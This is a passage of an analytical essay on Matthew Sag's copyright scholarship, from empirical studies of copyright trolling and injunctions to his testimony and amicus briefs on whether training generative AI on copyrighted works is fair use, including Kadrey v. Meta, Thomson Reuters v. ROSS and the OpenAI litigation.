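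Balganesh and Gelbach (2016), in *Debunking the Myth of the Copyright Troll Apocalypse*, replied that this could cover almost any aggressive plaintiff, including, it seemed, the record industry's association, which had targeted more than 35,000 people over file sharing from 2003 to 2008. Sag did not count the association as a troll because it wanted to deter copying, not to make money from lawsuits. Balganesh and Gelbach concluded that his real test was whether the plaintiff used litigation as an independent source of revenue, and they asked why that was wrong in itself.

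Their other criticism was based on Sag's own spreadsheet. One company, Malibu Media, had filed 2,144 of the 3,544 pornography suits, or about 60% (the critics give 66%). Everyone else's pornography filings fell from 693 in 2012 to 253 in 2013 and 15 in the first half of 2014. Malibu's rose from 318 in 2012 to 1,014 in 2013, and it filed another 812 in the first half of 2014. It sued fewer than four people per case on average, and by 2014 only one at a time. It made its own films and had about 50,000 paying subscribers. The very large suits that made the subject notorious were rare. In 2011, a man named Ott sued 15,551 people at once and dropped the case before learning who they were.

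Balganesh and Gelbach are right about mass suits. Sag's count includes every John Doe suit, even those against one person, while much of his text describes plaintiffs who sue hundreds or thousands of people together. He reported that Malibu had stopped suing people in groups, but he did not revise his general account to reflect this. Balganesh and Gelbach's point about Malibu is a weaker objection to his claim that a few litigants had taken over much of the federal copyright docket. In his later survey, Sag put Malibu's share of all copyright suits filed nationwide in 2014 at over 41.5%, and described John Doe litigation as a niche business. A list of filings doesn't show whether that business was trolling, because that depends on what Malibu wanted and how good its evidence was.

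Sag and Haskell put more weight on weaknesses in the evidence. An internet address usually identifies a household's router rather than the person who downloaded the film, and they argued that the plaintiffs' monitoring software was unreliable. Of the roughly 10,000 suits filed in six years, they found none that a plaintiff had won on the merits without the defendant admitting the conduct. Defence lawyers told them in confidence that as many as a third of their clients were innocent. Sag and Haskell said they would normally discount such a claim, but that it seemed plausible after they reviewed several cases in detail.

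Selection bias weakens both pieces of evidence. Most defendants settled or had the claims against them dropped, so courts rarely tested the plaintiffs' proof. Innocent people are probably more willing to pay a lawyer, so they may be overrepresented among a defence lawyer's clients. The article is also openly partisan, since Sag and Haskell wrote it as a guide for defendants and their lawyers.

Courts have mostly taken up a different passage from the 2015 article. It describes a plaintiff who is "more focused on the business of litigation" than on selling anything, and who seeks settlements from many defendants at a price just below the cost of a defence. On his website page *Copyright Trolling*, Sag calls this "the standard judicial formulation" and traces it to a July 2015 order in New York, in which the judge refused Malibu a subpoena. Two years earlier, a judge in Pennsylvania had said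 that Malibu was not a troll under the older definition, which covers someone who produces nothing and merely acquires the right to sue. How a court describes the same company can therefore depend on the definition it uses.

According to Sag, the Seventh Circuit cited his work in a 2017 case about house designs, and a judge in Washington, DC quoted his article with Haskell in 2018 on how the suits work. Colorado judges applied the idea to trademark suits in 2023. In *Impact and Influence*, Sag counts 39 federal decisions that cite his scholarship on any subject.

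### Injunctions after *eBay*

Sag also studied injunctions in copyright cases. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court rejected a general rule that a successful plaintiff receives a permanent injunction, and told judges to apply the usual four-part test first. Liu examined just over 500 copyright injunction decisions from 2006 to 2010 and concluded that most had ignored *eBay*, since only 11.3% cited it. Sag objected that this percentage had no baseline, because no court could have cited *eBay* before it was decided. Liu had also not compared how often owners asked for injunctions, or got them, before and after the ruling. If owners with weak claims stopped asking, the success rate could stay the same under a much stricter rule. Sag and Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, published their own study of the question in 2023, *Discovering eBay's Impact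 on Copyright Injunctions Through Empirical Evidence*.

### Ideology and argument at the Supreme Court

Much of Sag's work with Jacobi concerns how Supreme Court justices behave at oral argument, when they question lawyers for each side. In 2019 Sag and Jacobi published one article on justices who act as advocates and another on laughter in the courtroom. A third, published in 2023, covers interruptions and the changing role of the Chief Justice.

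Their 2009 study with Maxim Sytch is closer to his copyright research. They tested whether a justice's politics affected votes in intellectual property cases, which most specialists doubted. They examined individual justices' votes from 1954 to 2006 and, according to Sag's summary, found that more conservative justices were more likely to side with the owner of the right. The effect was significantly smaller than in some categories of cases about prominent social issues. Justices of all kinds were also more likely to favour the owner in copyright cases than in patent cases.

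The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to take those that have divided lower courts, so ideology may influence its decisions more than it does rulings in ordinary copyright suits. Beebe found no significant relationship between a judge's ideology and the result in more than 200 fair use rulings from 1978 to 2005. Sag suggests that practical demands such as managing a caseload may make ideology harder to detect in the lower courts.

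## Testimony, court briefs and their reception since 2023

When Sag testified before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee on 12 July 2023, no American court had ruled on whether fair use covers training generative AI. Sag (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said such training was "usually fair use" because it was non-expressive. To explain why, he described how GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, learned to complete the phrase "one of the most common". Before training, it would have been as likely to choose "watermelon" as "misconceptions". Training on vast amounts of text gradually changed its settings, so its preference for "misconceptions" came from no single source.

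Sag did not think that non-expressive use settled every case. A court might still rule against a commercial developer that had no lawful access to the works. He found it quite plausible that OpenAI had trained on pirate libraries of books, as a class action alleged. Ignoring a website's terms or its instructions to automated visitors might also count against a developer. A plaintiff might also object that a developer had extracted facts from a website and used them to replace it. Sag called this argument "plausible" but did not endorse it, and he found it hard to reconcile with the rule that facts are free to use.

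Sag told senators that copyright law needed no major overhaul and that overly strict rules would push AI development overseas. He also opposed treating computers as authors, but thought people who used AI as a tool could claim copyright if the result reflected their own conception in enough detail.

### Objections at the hearing

Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who helped design Marvel's Doctor Strange, disagreed with Sag most sharply. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), she testified that AI companies had taken almost all her work without consent, credit or compensation, and had then used artists' work "to compete with us directly in our own markets". She asked Congress to require consent, credit, compensation and transparency about training data.

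Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, said that training without permission was illegal and "completely unnecessary", because thousands of companies already obtained the digital rights they needed. Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, gave the example of Firefly, an image generator that Adobe had trained only on licensed stock images, openly licensed material and works out of copyright. Rao still wanted the government to support developers' access to data, and left the fair use question to the courts and Congress.

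Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, agreed with Sag on fair use. He said his company let artists opt out and had received requests covering more than 160 million images. Harleston answered that artists could hardly opt out if they did not know which works a developer had used.

In his testimony, Sag explained why a well-trained model should not reproduce Ortiz's pictures. His explanation did much less to answer her complaint about competition, because she can also lose a commission to an original AI-made picture.

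After the hearing, Sag wrote comments and reply comments to the Copyright Office in 2023 with Samuelson and another law professor, Christopher Jon Sprigman. In 2025 he sent the White House a submission on copyright for its AI Action Plan.

### Market dilution and *Kadrey v. Meta*

In 2025, a legal version of Ortiz's complaint, the theory of market dilution, gained official support. Under this theory, a large volume of AI-made works can count as harm under the fourth fair use factor even if none of them copies protected expression. The Copyright Office endorsed a form of the theory in a May report. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in northern California accepted it in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models.

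Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta on the training. He found it highly transformative, and noted that even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of them. The plaintiffs had barely argued dilution, and he called their case on it "so weak that it does not move the needle", as quoted in Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). But he expected better-prepared plaintiffs to win, and wrote that training without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) reports.

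Chhabria also rejected the comparison with search engines on which much of Sag's argument rests. In his view, a language model, unlike Google's book index, depends on the quality of the books' expression. He made this point under the second fair use factor, which rarely decides a case. It therefore left intact Sag's conclusion that training is transformative, but Chhabria did not accept Sag's claim that training makes no use of expression.

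In *Copyright and AI Training*, Sag says that Chhabria took the idea of "indirect substitution" in the dilution part of the ruling from Sag's 2024 article "Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI" but rejected the article's conclusion on the fourth factor. The opinion does use the phrase, which the U.S. Copyright Office also quotes in its case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Chhabria applied it to competition from new works in general.

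The best support for the theory is the wording of section 107, under which courts consider how a use affects the market for the copied work, whether or not the competing product infringes. The developer has already copied the whole book, and the court must decide whether to excuse that copying. If the copying helps a machine produce thousands of romance novels at almost no cost, a novelist may lose as many readers as she would to piracy, and have less reason to write. Chhabria thought earlier cases were a poor guide because they usually involved one original and one later work. Some evidence also suggests that people in the industry expected such competition. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would increasingly worry "about us substituting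 for them on Amazon".

In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag calls dilution "a losing theory". He argues that copyright gives each owner rights in particular works, while dilution is a speculative harm to authors as a group. Causation is also a serious problem for the theory. If Meta had left one novel out of Llama's training data, the model would probably have been just as able to write competing novels, so that novel's author could hardly show that copying her book had reduced her sales.

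However, courts applying the fourth factor also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, and leaving out every novel might make a large difference. Sag's prediction that dilution will be "impossible to prove in practice" is also premature, since plaintiffs could compare sales in genres with many AI-made books to sales elsewhere. His argument from principle is stronger. Novelists have always learned from earlier novelists and competed with them, and copyright has never made them pay for that. Judge William Alsup reasoned similarly in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which he decided in the same court and month as *Kadrey*. He also found training on books transformative, and thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people whenever they drew on a book they had read.

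### Whether developers could buy permission

Sag also argues that no developer could get permission for all the text that a leading model needs, because it comes from hundreds of millions or even billions of people. The text is enormously valuable in bulk, but each person's contribution adds almost nothing, so finding, negotiating with and paying the owners would usually cost more than the permissions were worth. If a developer set aside $1 billion for 500 million people, each would get $2. Supporters of licensing often point to ASCAP, which distributes royalties to songwriters. Sag replies that paying a few million people is very different from paying billions.

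Rights holders answer that developers already buy licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents creators and copyright owners, told the court in the OpenAI litigation that "robust licensing markets" for AI training exist. Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* page records that authors asked in January 2026 for details of OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Disney, which they hoped would show that such a market was feasible.

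Sag thinks these deals prove much less than rights holders claim. In some, a developer buys access to valuable material it could not otherwise get, such as Reddit's data. In others, it buys protection from a lawsuit. Neither kind of deal shows that a developer could get permission across the whole internet. He adds that owners have no right to charge for transformative uses. Without some such limit, an owner could defeat any fair use defence by pointing to the fee the defendant had not paid.

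The cost argument is convincing for forum posts and personal blogs. It is weaker for *The New York Times* or a large publisher, because a developer can easily identify these owners and negotiate for a whole archive. Being unable to pay everyone does not explain why a developer should pay none of these owners. Sag's better argument is that a ruling against fair use would also apply to millions of people whom no developer could find.

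### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

In 2025, Sag and other copyright professors filed an amicus brief in a case between Thomson Reuters and ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in each judicial opinion. ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to prepare about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from opinions. LegalEase's writers based the questions on thousands of headnotes. ROSS used the memos to teach its software which passages answered which questions. The finished product showed users only passages from opinions, which anyone may copy.

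According to Sag's later account, the professors argued that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. The opinion also held that copying them was not fair use, because ROSS used them for "a highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had run advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms had switched. The trial judge had found that ROSS infringed 2,243 headnotes.

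*ROSS* is harder for Sag to explain than *Kadrey*. ROSS's users never saw a headnote, so its copying looks like a non-expressive use by his own definition, but the court still found it unfair. The ruling suggests that copying may be unfair even when the public never sees the original expression, if the copier uses the work to build a direct competitor to its owner's product.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that ROSS's software was not generative, because it created no new expression. Developers of generative models can therefore argue that their products have far more varied purposes than a legal search engine. Rights holders see less of a difference, as Madigan (2026) makes clear in the title of an article for the Copyright Alliance, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The ruling does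 not bind the New York judge in the OpenAI litigation, whose court is in a different circuit.

### The Justice Department and the Delhi High Court

The US government had entered the OpenAI litigation four weeks before the *ROSS* ruling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, argued that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. The department wanted the court to judge training separately from a model's later output. It reasoned that training alone shows the public nothing and so cannot replace the original. If a model did reproduce an article, the department argued, the owner could sue over that output.

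The department rejected market dilution outright and called the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare". It noted that the writer Joan Didion had typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and argued that under Chhabria's theory she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. But one admirer of Hemingway cannot flood the market for fiction, and the comparison leaves out scale, which was Chhabria's reason for treating AI differently.

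The department also warned that licence fees would weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals, and that perhaps only the largest could afford them. It took no position on whether a licensing system would be feasible. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag said the department should have explained why licensing could not cover billions of works. He otherwise agreed with most of the statement and called it "a huge victory for OpenAI", though he noted that the judge could ignore it. The department did not cite Sag or use the term "non-expressive use", but its argument about training closely follows his.

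Sag disagreed mainly with the strict separation of training from outputs, which he called "a little bit too categorical". He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced close imitations of them. He wrote that it would be "extraordinarily artificial" to ignore those imitations when deciding whether the training was fair. He accepted that training and output are legally distinct, and that a few extracts obtained under abnormal conditions prove little. His position is more sensible than the department's, because the claim that training is transformative depends partly on what the model does afterwards.

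Sag's work also figured in an Indian case, *ANI v. OpenAI*, in which the Delhi High Court declined on 24 July 2026 to stop OpenAI from using copyrighted news for training. According to Sag, the court found this use to be prima facie fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. Arul George Scaria, a professor whom the court had appointed to advise it, drew at length on Sag's 2023 article about copyright safety. The judgment cites a different article, by Sag and Peter Yu, to explain how developers train models. This shows that the court found the article's technical account useful, but not that it adopted Sag's legal theory.

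### The brief in the OpenAI litigation

The American litigation combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times*, other news publishers and a proposed class of authors. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Sag calls the litigation arguably one of the most important generative AI cases and says the ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. The Delhi court had already considered such a claim, though only provisionally.

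Sag (2026) filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* on 29 October in support of neither party. He states that he has no direct interest in the outcome, that no party's lawyer wrote any of the brief, and that nobody else contributed money for it. However, he agrees with OpenAI on most of the contested questions. He argues that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge a model by what it produces in realistic use. He also opposes the market dilution theory and denies that developers could license the internet.

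That last argument matters because OpenAI's models can reproduce some of their training data. Sag concedes that even a tiny percentage of that data may be a lot of text. A model that memorized 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) would retain 100 million. But he considers memorization mostly irrelevant unless the model ordinarily reproduces protected expression for its users. *The New York Times* alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles, so the judge will have to consider how often that happens without elaborate prompting.

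Sag identifies two points that could go against OpenAI. One is indirect expressive substitution, which means using information extracted from a particular source to make a direct substitute for it. A chatbot that gave readers the findings of a newspaper's investigation might do this without copying a sentence. If enough readers stopped visiting the newspaper, it would have less reason to pay for further investigations. Sag thinks the court could weigh this harm under the fourth fair use factor.

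This argument is close to the one Sag declined to endorse before the Senate in 2023, and it goes further than the Justice Department's position that outputs without substantial similarity cannot cause relevant harm. It is narrower than market dilution, and easier to prove, because the plaintiff must show harm to a particular source. But it is hard to reconcile with Sag's usual emphasis on the freedom to reuse facts. A rival newspaper may report the same findings in its own words, and he would need to explain why a chatbot's version should be treated differently.

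Sag also addresses books from pirate libraries. In *Bartz*, Alsup held that fair use covered Anthropic's training but not its collection of pirated books, which he treated as a separate use. Chhabria instead considered Meta's downloads in light of the training they served. Sag prefers Chhabria's approach where the downloading is part of the training process, but would still let piracy count against the developer under the fourth fair use factor if it bypassed a real market for lawful access. Because publishers did not generally sell digital collections for training at the time, he thinks the judge must decide, as a question of fact, whether OpenAI could reasonably have bought and scanned millions of printed books.

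Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November 2026. Hendrix lists Sag's brief among those supporting neither party. Kang counts 29 briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither, and reports that at least 44 of the 56 discussed market dilution. Stein had not ruled on fair use as of 20 November.
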